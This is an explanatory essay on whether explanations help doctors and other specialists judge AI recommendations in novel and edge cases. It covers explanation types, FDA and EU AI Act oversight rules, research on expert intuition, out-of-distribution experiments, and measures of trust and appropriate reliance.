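# How specialists judge AI recommendations in novel and edge cases, and whether explanations help

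## What explanations are supposed to do for a specialist

Doctors, pilots, air traffic controllers and other specialists increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recommend a decision on the case in front of them. The specialist may accept, change or reject the recommendation. Developers often attach an explanation, meaning anything on the screen that gives a reason for the recommendation. Recommendations are sometimes wrong, and the usual argument for explanations is that they help the specialist tell which ones. That help would be most valuable in novel cases, which are unlike those the specialist, the system or both have handled before, because the specialist's experience and the system's track record offer little guidance there.

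An intensive care doctor is treating a woman who is 24 weeks pregnant and in septic shock, a condition in which an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Most of the doctor's patients are over sixty, and she has seen this combination once. The ward's AI system recommends noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, at 0.25 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The doctor would have started at 0.10, and she has a few minutes to decide. The case is novel to her and probably to the system too, since its training data included few pregnant women. The system shows a list of the factors behind its recommendation next to the dose.

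### The main kinds of explanation

The list on her screen is a feature importance explanation. It ranks the inputs by how much each one pushed the recommendation up or down. Low blood pressure might come first, then a fast heart rate, then a blood test result. A simple model might multiply each measurement by a fixed weight and add up the results. Each measurement's contribution is then its weight times the difference between this patient's value and the average patient's. If the model adds 0.002 to the dose for every unit of blood pressure below average, a patient 30 units below average gets an extra 0.06 because of blood pressure.

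A neural network can pass the measurements through millions of interacting weights, so people can't read each factor's share directly from the model, and a separate method has to approximate it. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) expect such approximations to be less accurate than explanations from models that people can read directly. They add that developers tend to choose neural networks anyway, because the simpler models perform worse for many uses.

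For images, the counterpart is a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. A system that flags pneumonia on a chest X-ray might colour a patch at the base of the right lung. If it instead colours a label in the corner of the film, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the flag.

Other systems retrieve similar cases. The intensive care doctor might see five earlier patients with comparable measurements, along with the doses they received and how they fared. She might also notice that none of the five was pregnant.

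A counterfactual gives a change in the inputs, usually a small one, that would have altered the recommendation. For example, with a heart rate of 95 instead of 125, the system would have proposed a dose of 0.12. This describes how the system behaves and does not mean that the patient would need less of the drug if her heart slowed down.

Finally, a language model, a system that generates text, can write a rationale explaining that the patient is in septic shock, that her blood pressure has not responded to fluids and that guidelines recommend noradrenaline. The rationale reads as easily as a colleague's note, and the doctor can look up the guideline, but that ease is also a hazard. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical uses, warn that fluent output can omit critical alternatives, amplify false premises or convey unjustified certainty.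 For example, a rationale might never mention pregnancy, and a doctor in a hurry could easily miss the omission.

Feature rankings, heat maps and counterfactuals describe how the system used its inputs. Similar cases and written rationales can also include outside information, such as past outcomes or a guideline, that the doctor can compare with the current patient.

### The argument

The case for giving specialists any of these in unfamiliar cases rests on three premises, which its supporters seldom set out separately:

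1. Specialists notice when a recommendation needs scrutiny, and they act on their doubts.
2. Right and wrong recommendations come with explanations that differ.
3. Specialists can see the difference even in an unfamiliar case.

If all three hold, explanations improve decisions in such cases.

The pregnant patient shows how an explanation could help. In the middle months of pregnancy, healthy women tend to have lower blood pressure and a faster pulse than other adults. The high dose surprises the doctor, so she reads the list. Low blood pressure and a fast pulse are at the top, and pregnancy isn't listed. She concludes that the system has counted normal features of pregnancy as signs of more severe shock, and she starts with a lower dose. If the top item had been a high level of lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, she might have decided that the patient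 was sicker than she had thought and accepted the higher dose. The same explanation method would have helped her reject a wrong recommendation and accept a right one.

Each step can fail separately. On a busy night she may accept the dose without reading the list. The list may look much the same whether the dose is right or wrong, for instance if the system weighs the right factors but still arrives at a bad number. Or the list may contain a clue that she doesn't know enough about pregnancy to recognise. If any step fails, the explanation could still be useful in other ways, by drawing attention to an overlooked test result or giving her something to tell the family, but it would not help her judge whether the dose is right.

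Explanations should help doctors follow right recommendations and reject wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Making doctors warier is not enough, because when most recommendations are right, their doubt has to fall mainly on the wrong ones to improve their decisions. Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations in unfamiliar cases are right, and that a doctor who follows them all decides correctly 80 times. Explanations then lead her to reject ten of the wrong recommendations and ten of the right ones. Even if she replaces all ten wrong recommendations with correct decisions, she loses the same number if her replacements for the right ones are mistaken. She would still decide correctly only 80 times, despite rejecting half of the wrong recommendations and only an eighth of the right ones.

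### The strongest statement of the case

Amann and colleagues make one of the most forceful cases for explanations in medicine. They conclude that omitting explanations from clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine and may harm patients. Their paper is a conceptual analysis from technological, legal, medical and patient perspectives, and it reports no experiment of its own.

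The medical part of that reasoning compares AI systems with laboratory tests. Doctors know in general which chemical reactions produce a test result, but they cannot explain why a particular sample gave a particular value. The argument is that AI systems can offer more, because they can show which inputs mattered for a particular patient as well as which ones matter in general. A doctor can check this information for signs of a false prediction, such as an unusual pattern of factors in a patient who lies outside the sample on which the developers built the system. This is where the argument applies most directly to cases that are novel to the system.

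Amann and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. Medical data contain noise and recording mistakes, so any model will make some random errors. Systematic errors arise for patients whom the training data do not represent. Amann and colleagues expect explanations to settle disagreements between doctor and system mostly when the error is systematic, whether the doctor or the system is wrong. They concede that random errors are much harder to identify. If the doctor agrees with a randomly wrong recommendation, the error will probably go unnoticed.

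For novel cases, the concession weakens the argument less than it might seem to. If a system treats a pregnant woman as a non-pregnant adult, the error is systematic, and explanations should expose systematic errors. According to the paper, explanations should also be particularly useful when a recommendation is "strongly out of line with a clinician's expectations", because the doctor can then check whether the factors behind it make clinical sense. A dose two and a half times what the doctor had in mind would be such a recommendation.

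But this check draws on the doctor's experience and clinical judgement. When a case is new to her, she has less experience to draw on, and her expectations may be wrong or too vague for any dose to surprise her. The argument is strongest when the case is new to the system but familiar to the specialist, as it might be to an obstetric anaesthetist, and weaker when the case is new to both. Amann and colleagues do not distinguish between these situations.

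Their examples of explanations catching an error come from software development. One is an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Another is a model from Mount Sinai hospital that was very good at identifying high-risk patients from X-rays but did badly in other hospitals, because it had been responding to traces of the particular machine Mount Sinai used for its high-risk intensive care patients. They argue that an explanation method would reveal such a shortcut before the product reached clinical validation. That is plausible, but a developer can spend a week looking through hundreds of explanations and notice the same irrelevant feature recurring, while a doctor has only one explanation for one patient. They themselves note that methods for developers can be more complex than those for clinicians, and that physicians will rarely have time to analyze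 in depth why they and the system disagree.

Amann and colleagues also consider the opposing view that doctors may use a system without knowing why it works if careful validation has shown that it performs well. They accept that medicine already relies on treatments whose effects doctors know only from experience, but they don't think this justifies leaving out explanations. They reply that withholding an explanation where one is possible makes physicians less able to catch misclassifications of individual patients. They also cite Grote and colleagues, who hold that an opaque system does not give a doctor enough grounds to defer to it and may push her into following its output to avoid blame. The reply about individual patients is the one that matters for decisions, and it assumes that doctors catch more errors when they have an explanation. Validation figures are averages over many patients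 and may be a poor guide to a rare one, so it is reasonable to want something more specific, but whether an explanation provides it is an empirical question.

### How the argument entered regulation

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision support software from the medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's nonbinding guidance, explains which software is excluded. The current version, issued on 29 January 2026, lists four criteria that software must meet. Criterion 4, which is close to the argument above, requires that the developer intend the software to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

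For this purpose, FDA recommends showing much more than a ranking of factors. Developers should identify the intended patients and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the system works. They should describe the data behind it, so that a clinician can judge whether those data represent her patients, and report validation results, including any groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. For the individual patient, the software should flag missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. A doctor who learns from this information that the developers never tested the dosing system on pregnant women has good reason to be cautious before she looks at any list of factors.

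In the guidance, FDA also does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. It expects automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems, to increase when a situation calls for urgent action. At a town hall on 11 March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials gave the example of a program that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements on this program if it meets the other criteria, but the same program fails Criterion 4 if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A noradrenaline dose for a patient in shock is even more urgent, so FDA does not count on a review of the reasons to keep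 the intensive care doctor from relying on the system, and it regulates the software as a device.

The European Union's AI Act approaches the matter through human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026 and marks no part of it as amended. Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate:

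- to understand its capacities and limitations and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- to remain aware of automation bias;
- to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
- to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on much the same assumptions as the argument for explanations, since a power to override protects a patient only if the doctor can tell when to use it. But it does not prescribe an explanation for each recommendation. It requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" but sets no measure of whether they catch wrong outputs. It also calls for awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

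These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Medical devices are in the later group, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, but a proposed reform, not yet law, may exempt them before then. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes the Commission's December 2025 proposal to free AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to adopt specific rules later. The European Parliament's public health committee has since backed removing requirements that duplicate those in the device rules, but its members still want medical institutions to have rules on human supervision of high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's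 *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

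## What makes a case novel or an edge case

FDA and the EU both expect specialists to notice when a recommendation deserves doubt. How hard that is depends on what is unusual about the case, and people use "novel" and "edge case" for at least six different situations:

- A rare case belongs to a kind that seldom occurs. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, used data on 17,464 people in Singapore for a lung cancer model. Fewer than 2% had the disease, but that still gave the researchers over 300 examples of it.
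- An atypical case belongs to a common kind but looks unlike most of its members, such as a heart attack without chest pain. AI systems for skin lesions also struggle with atypical features.
- An out-of-distribution case comes from a different population of cases than the system's training data, for instance a retinal scan from a hospital with a different scanner.
- A case outside the system's scope calls for an answer that the system cannot give. Software that grades diabetic eye disease has no output for glaucoma, even if the photograph resembles thousands in its training data.
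- A case close to a decision boundary lies near the line between two recommendations. If a system recommends a statin at a heart disease risk of 10% or more, a patient at 9.9% is close to the boundary and may be ordinary in every other way.
- A disputed case divides qualified specialists. Sleep specialists mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep visible in brain recordings, and they often disagree about them, particularly across institutions, according to Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*.

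These situations overlap. The pregnant woman in septic shock is a rare case on her ward and probably out of distribution for the system. She is also outside its scope if the developers didn't intend it for pregnant patients. Strictly speaking, the term "edge case" best fits scope and boundary cases, because they lie at the limit of what a system or rule can handle.

These kinds of cases need different remedies, and mistakes in some are more harmful than in others. More training data can help with a rare disease, but it won't settle a case on which specialists disagree, and such a case leaves researchers no firm answer to score decisions against. A mistake near a decision boundary often does little harm, since a patient at 9.9% has almost the same risk as one at 10.1%. An out-of-distribution case can be more dangerous, because the recommendation may be badly wrong while the case looks normal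 to the specialist.

### Familiar to the specialist, the system or both

The same patient can be new to one doctor and routine for another, and the system's training data may or may not include similar patients. That gives four combinations:

| The case is | Example with the noradrenaline system | Who is likelier to be right | Can either tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to both | A man of seventy in shock from pneumonia | Usually both; if they disagree, whichever has the better record on such patients | Yes, if someone has kept that record |
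| Familiar to the specialist, new to the system | The pregnant woman, treated by an obstetric anaesthetist | Usually the specialist | The anaesthetist may see that the dose is wrong; the system gives no sign unless developers have built in a check |
| New to the specialist, familiar to the system | A newly qualified doctor's first patient in shock | Usually the system | The doctor knows that she lacks experience, but not how many similar patients the training data contained |
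| New to both | The pregnant woman, treated by the intensive care doctor | Neither has a clear advantage | The doctor may notice that the patient is unusual, which doesn't tell her the right dose |

The last combination is the hardest. If the doctor and the system disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but she has no record she can use to judge which. Agreement shouldn't reassure her much either, because her habits and the system's training data both come from older patients who were not pregnant, so both may make the same mistake. Her best option may be to phone the obstetric anaesthetist, who knows such patients.

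She also can't safely work out from ordinary cases how much weight to give her own judgement. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of this idea in which researchers fitted a formula that gave separate weights to human and AI forecasts, then applied it to a topic they had left out. The formula lost little or no accuracy on some topics, and it even did better on questions about prices. But the relation between human and AI forecasts changed from topic to topic in ways that were hard to anticipate. The test did not involve specialists deciding about patients, though the same difficulty seems likely to arise there.

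### Broken legs

Specialists have the strongest case for overruling a system when they know a fact that the system lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example, in which a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the injury would be right to ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

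Yet Meehl is better known for showing how well formulas perform compared with people. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes his 1954 review of about 20 studies that compared simple statistical models with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists. The models were more accurate in almost every comparison, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. A later analysis of 136 studies found that the formula was more accurate in 63 and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

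If the clinicians' additional facts had often been broken legs, the clinicians should have won more often. This is the basis for the objection that people see too many broken legs. Suppose a specialist receives 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and ten of the cases contain a real broken leg that makes the recommendation wrong. In the other cases, the system is right 90% of the time. The specialist spots all ten broken legs, but she also overrides the system in 50 other cases where the facts don't justify it. Five of those overrides happen to correct an error, and 45 spoil a right answer. In total, she fixes 15 decisions and spoils 45.

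The objection is weaker for novel cases than for routine ones. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the formulas' advantage to consistency, since people often give different answers when they see the same case twice. Clinicians could therefore be less accurate than a formula overall even if the exceptions they made were sound. A formula also needs a set of similar cases to draw on, and conditions that are unlikely to change. The studies probably tested formulas mostly where both requirements were met, so they are weaker evidence about patients unlike any in the data.

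A broken leg is also an unusually clear exception, because it is easy to recognise and its effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious. Pregnancy is just as easy to establish, but its effect on the dose is less clear. The intensive care doctor knows that pregnancy lowers normal blood pressure, but not how much less noradrenaline this patient needs, so she has better grounds for doubting a dose of 0.25 than for choosing 0.10.

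Specialists often make exceptions to AI recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. They agreed with the AI system in 97% of the cases it called negative and 84% of those it called positive, and in the first year they rejected 30% of the clots it detected. A rejection may correct an AI error or mistakenly treat an ordinary case as an exception, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show how often each happened.

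### When a specialist's intuition is reliable

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein studied experts such as fire commanders at work. They still agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

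Nurses in neonatal intensive care see both novel and edge cases. Klein's colleagues studied nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it, but detailed interviews about particular incidents revealed a range of cues. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with long experience on an adult ward might have found them reassuring.

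In a novel case the first condition may still hold. A pregnant woman's body responds to noradrenaline in a regular way, whether or not the doctor has learned how. The second condition fails almost by definition, because the doctor has had no practice with such patients. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. The same physics still applies, but the firefighters can't tell from experience when this building will fall.

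Treating a few more such patients may not help much if the feedback is poor. A patient who recovers on the lower dose might have recovered faster on the higher one, and the doctor will never find out. Feedback can also reinforce a bad habit. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was infecting them himself.

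Few cases are new in every respect, though. The intensive care doctor has treated hundreds of patients in shock, and some of what she learned from them applies here. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for when a professional has real skill in some parts of the job and little in others. They think this is the norm, and that both professionals and observers find it difficult to tell where the skill ends. Their conditions also apply only to intuition. A doctor with time can reason from physiology, look up the guideline or ask a colleague.

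The doctor's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy. Kahneman and Klein also count the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as a mark of real expertise. So the doctor may be right that something about this patient is unusual, but she should still put little weight on how certain she feels about the 0.10.

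### An experiment with cases new to the system

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people can improve more on an AI's performance when the cases come from a different population than its training data. In earlier experiments, people with AI help had seldom done better than the AI alone. Liu and colleagues suspected this was partly because the test cases usually came from the same population as the training data, where AI performs best.

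Participants completed three prediction tasks. In the first, they saw seven facts about a defendant, such as age, offence and prior arrests, and judged whether the person would violate the terms of pretrial release. In the second, they judged from similar facts whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short online biography and decided whether it described a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

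To create out-of-distribution cases, the researchers trained the models on only part of the data. The two models for defendants learned from people aged at least 25 and at least 26 respectively, and the biography model from texts of 281 characters or more. The test then included younger defendants and shorter biographies. These are mild forms of novelty, but they lowered the models' accuracy. The table gives the percentage of right answers by people without AI help and by the AI alone:

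| Task | People, in-distribution | AI, in-distribution | People, out-of-distribution | AI, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Professions | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

For each task, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 crowdworkers, and each participant judged ten cases of each type. One group worked without AI. The others received explanations while they practised, and some also received recommendations with explanations while making their decisions. A static explanation coloured the facts or words that counted for or against the prediction. An interactive explanation let participants change a defendant's age, or delete a word from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

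Every group did worse than the AI alone on in-distribution cases in all three tasks, and no group did significantly better than the AI alone on out-of-distribution cases. The gap was generally smaller on out-of-distribution cases, but that doesn't mean people had improved. The AI was right 55% of the time on young defendants awaiting trial, where guessing would have been right 50% of the time. People without help also did worse on young defendants than on older ones.

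In the pretrial task, participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at detecting AI mistakes in such cases, but the same difference appeared among participants who never saw a prediction and so couldn't have been catching the AI's mistakes. At least part of the difference must therefore have another cause. Perhaps people and the model relied on different patterns when they judged young defendants.

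Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy over static ones in any task or reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In both tasks about defendants, participants with interactive explanations were still more likely to call the AI's help useful. They were also more likely to name race and sex as important to their decisions about reoffending. In the pretrial task, they were less likely to name the three facts that best predicted the outcome. Every group that saw recommendations also saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none.

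The crowdworkers were not specialists, and most had presumably never had to predict what a defendant would do. For them, the young defendants come closest to cases that are new to both the person and the system. The short biographies are nearer to cases that are familiar to the person but new to the system, and the system still led on these by 8 percentage points. People do better than the system on such cases only if the novelty lowers the system's performance by more than its original lead. Specialists start with more knowledge than crowdworkers, so a smaller drop may be enough to put them ahead.

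Few experiments have tested how specialists judge AI recommendations in novel cases. Kraft and colleagues cite reviews in which only about 5% of evaluations of AI explanations had real users do real tasks. Studies that also separate familiar from novel cases are even rarer. In one of the closest recent tests, Wang and colleagues asked five medical experts to judge an AI system's classifications of blood cells, each shown with a score for the system's uncertainty. The test did not compare familiar cells with novel ones.

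### Recognising that a case is new to the system

A specialist can often tell when a case is unusual for her, but it is harder for her to judge whether it is unusual for the system, because she can't see the training data. The Mount Sinai model relied on machine traces in X-rays, and a radiologist at another hospital would have seen nothing odd about an X-ray without them. Conversely, a disease that the specialist has never seen may be common in the data. FDA recommends a description of the data, but it would probably not warn her about every change of equipment or unusual combination of measurements.

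An automatic out-of-distribution warning could supply some of what she can't see. The method of Wang and colleagues works in three steps:

1. The system compresses the case into a small set of features, which it uses for its prediction.
2. A second part, trained on the same data, tries to rebuild the original case from those features. It tends to do this badly when the case is unlike the training data.
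3. The method multiplies the error in each input by that input's share of influence on the prediction, and adds up the results.

The uncertainty score is the sum of w × |x − x′| over all inputs, where x is the original value, x′ is the rebuilt value and w is the input's share of influence on the prediction. An error in rebuilding a measurement that hardly affects the prediction therefore adds little to the score.

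Wang and colleagues tested several such scores on a system for retinal scans. Their measure is equivalent to how often a randomly chosen new scan gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so a useless score would get 50%. On scans of diseases absent from the training data, their own method reached 98%. A common alternative, which looks at how evenly the system spreads its probability over the possible diagnoses, reached 39%, meaning it tended to give lower uncertainty scores to the new diseases than to the familiar ones. The same alternative reached 88% on unfamiliar types of blood cell, so a developer can't assume that a score that works for one kind of case will work for another. The 98% result comes from the method's own developers and needs independent confirmation.

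Even when a warning correctly flags a case as novel, the recommendation can still be right. The new method also separated familiar scans from scans of the same diseases from a different dataset 96% of the time, and a system may well diagnose some of the latter correctly. False alarms are another problem when novel cases are rare. If 10 of 1,000 cases are novel, a warning that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will go off 108 times, but only nine times for a novel case. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (2025), which argues for such alerts in dementia care, warns of alarm fatigue and undue doubt.

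Specialists also have to respond to the warning. In the blood cell test, the five experts could see the uncertainty score but still agreed with a wrong classification in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to prevent over-reliance. But half of the 30 responses concerned classifications with low uncertainty, where the score gave the experts reason to agree, so the total doesn't show that they ignored warnings.

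A warning is more useful if it also shows what information is missing. In one lung cancer example from Wang and colleagues, the system wrongly predicted cancer in a 71-year-old smoker, and their method traced much of the uncertainty to the entry for smoking. An oncologist said that a yes or no was not enough and that doctors must know how much the man smokes. *Beyond Black-Box AI* suggests showing the earlier case behind the system's judgement, so that the clinician can look for an unusual fact that sets the new patient apart. In the blood cell test, however, the explanations of uncertainty sometimes backfired. In four responses, the expert became more confident in a wrong classification that had a low uncertainty score, and said that the explanation matched their own reasons for being unsure.

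Developers could instead withhold doubtful recommendations. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that answer questions about medical images, proposes showing clinicians a recommendation only when the system is sufficiently confident. This would spare clinicians from checking doubtful ones. Withholding would protect patients with unfamiliar conditions only if the system's confidence fell in such cases, and the retinal scans show that it may not. If confidence did fall for the pregnant patient, the intensive care doctor would no longer see the misleading dose of 0.25, but she would still have to decide whether 0.10 was right.

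## Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

If the intensive care doctor gives the pregnant woman 0.25 micrograms of noradrenaline after all, a colleague can see what she did. The colleague can't see whether she believed in the dose, or whether it was right for this patient. Researchers use separate terms for these things:

- Trustworthiness is how likely a recommendation is to be right in the case at hand, whatever anyone believes about it.
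- Trust is the specialist's belief that the recommendation is right or that the system is dependable.
- Reliance is what the specialist does with the recommendation.

Appropriate reliance means following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, which a specialist can do without trusting the system.

Some definitions of trust also require that the person has something to lose. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) describe trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability under uncertainty. Of the studies they reviewed, 57 measured trust, mostly by asking people. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that an experiment doesn't measure trust if the participants already know the answer and don't depend on the AI.

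### Warranted trust

People trust a system to do a particular thing, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. Proposing a safe dose and keeping patient data private are separate contracts. Trust also depends on context, so a doctor may trust a dosing system for 70-year-old men but not for pregnant women.

For a specialist, the most useful contract specifies when the system is likely to be right, rather than only how often. Suppose a system that answers yes or no is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. An explanation then shows that it is right for 80% of patients over sixty and 20% of younger ones. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but the doctor now knows when to follow it. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar example to argue that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

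"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" calls trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system worse could lower the trust. A developer with a large budget can afford both an accurate model and a polished interface, so a doctor who trusts the system because of its interface will often be trusting an accurate model. Her trust is still unwarranted, because she would keep trusting the system if someone replaced the model with a bad one.

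Jacovi and colleagues turn this into an experiment in which researchers measure trust, change the quality of the system, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. But a short experiment could give the wrong answer. If a doctor trusts a system because of a careful validation study, secretly degrading the system for an afternoon may not change her mind, even though her trust had a good basis. She would need feedback on enough cases to notice the difference, and she seldom gets feedback on novel cases.

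Warranted trust has two sources in their account. Intrinsic trust arises when a doctor understands how the system reached its recommendation and the process matches her idea of sound reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's performance, for instance on a test set. A doctor who doesn't know what sound reasoning looks like in a case can't gain intrinsic trust, however simple the system is. Extrinsic trust requires test cases that resemble the ones she will face. When a case is new to both the doctor and the system, she may therefore have no basis for either kind of trust.

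### When belief, action and outcome come apart

A doctor who trusts a system because its interface looks polished may follow its recommended dose, and the dose may be right. By the usual definition, she has relied on the system appropriately. Researchers who score only her decision will rate her the same as a colleague who checked the dose against the patient's lactate, and will see a difference between them only when the system makes a mistake.

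On another night she distrusts the system but has four patients to see at once, so she accepts its dose. She relies on it completely, though she trusts it little. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. Even without time pressure, what people say about their reliance is only loosely related to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

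Now suppose the system recommends a high dose for a man whose monitor shows normal blood pressure. The monitor passed its check that morning, so the doctor trusts it and rejects the recommendation. An hour later, a nurse finds the pressure sensor has slipped below the level of the heart, which makes readings too high. The man's pressure was dangerously low, so the recommendation was right. The doctor's reliance was therefore inappropriate, although most doctors would want her to do the same next time.

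Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two standards that people often confuse. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the recommendation turned out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance depends on whether following it was the better choice, given how well the specialist and the system could each be expected to perform. The doctor with the faulty monitor fails the first standard but may well pass the second. Most experiments grade outcomes, because they have a reference answer for each case but no record of what each participant had reason to believe. This matters little over hundreds of ordinary cases, since good strategies produce more right answers, but in a single novel case a good strategy can lead to a wrong answer and be graded as a failure.

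### How far advice moves a decision

The simplest measures describe reliance without asking whether it was appropriate. For a number such as a dose, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the doctor first thinks of 0.10, sees advice of 0.25 and settles on 0.16, the weight is 0.06 / 0.15, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when her first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. A weight of 0.4 also doesn't show whether she did well. Her final answer was exactly right if the correct dose was 0.16, but if it was 0.10, she should have kept her first answer.

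For choices between categories, the counterpart is the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. Another common measure, the agreement fraction, is how often the final answer matches the AI's. High agreement is weak evidence of reliance, because two good diagnosticians will agree on most patients without consulting each other. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first.

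### Complementary performance

A specialist and an AI achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either does alone. Take 100 invented cases, 80 routine and 20 edge cases, each calling for a yes or a no. The table shows how many right decisions three policies produce:

| Policy | Routine cases (80) | Edge cases (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist decides alone | 68 | 14 | 82 |
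| She always follows the AI | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| She follows the AI only in routine cases | 76 | 14 | 90 |

If she always follows the AI, she avoids eight routine mistakes but makes two more edge-case mistakes, so her total number of correct answers rises by six. A hospital that looked only at the total would miss the extra edge-case mistakes. Always following the AI is worse than deciding alone if an edge-case mistake does more than four times as much harm as a routine one.

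Only the policy of following the AI in routine cases gives complementary performance, and it requires her to know which cases are routine. Suppose she recognises half of the edge cases and mistakes eight routine cases for edge cases. If she and the AI are as accurate on the cases she misjudges as on the others, she can expect about 88.2 right decisions, and the policy loses almost all of its advantage over always following the AI.

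Complementary performance is a demanding standard because the specialist and the AI together must do better than either would alone. A specialist whose score rises from 82 to 86 with the AI's help has improved, but the team misses the standard if the AI alone would have scored 88. Fok and Weld accept that AI assistance can be useful without meeting this standard, but they want a clear account of why anyone would accept a team that does worse than the AI.

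### Correcting mistakes and resisting bad advice

Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023 that score right and wrong advice separately. The specialist answers first, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. With the definitions that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, the measures are:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

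relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose that, in the 100 cases, the specialist and the AI disagree in 12 routine and 8 edge cases. The AI is right in 10 of the routine disagreements and 3 of the edge-case ones, which fits the totals in the table. These disagreements give her 13 wrong first answers to correct and 7 right ones to keep. If she always follows the AI, her relative AI reliance is 100% and her relative self-reliance is 0%. If she follows it only in routine cases, her relative AI reliance is 77% (10 of 13) and her relative self-reliance is 71% (5 of 7).

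Relative AI reliance means little without relative self-reliance, and vice versa, because a person can raise the first just by following more advice, whether right or wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports such a trade-off. Explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that ranked factors, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

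*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Anyone who follows both equally often scores 1, whether they follow all of the advice or half of it. The specialist who follows the AI only in routine cases scores 77% / 29%, or about 2.7.

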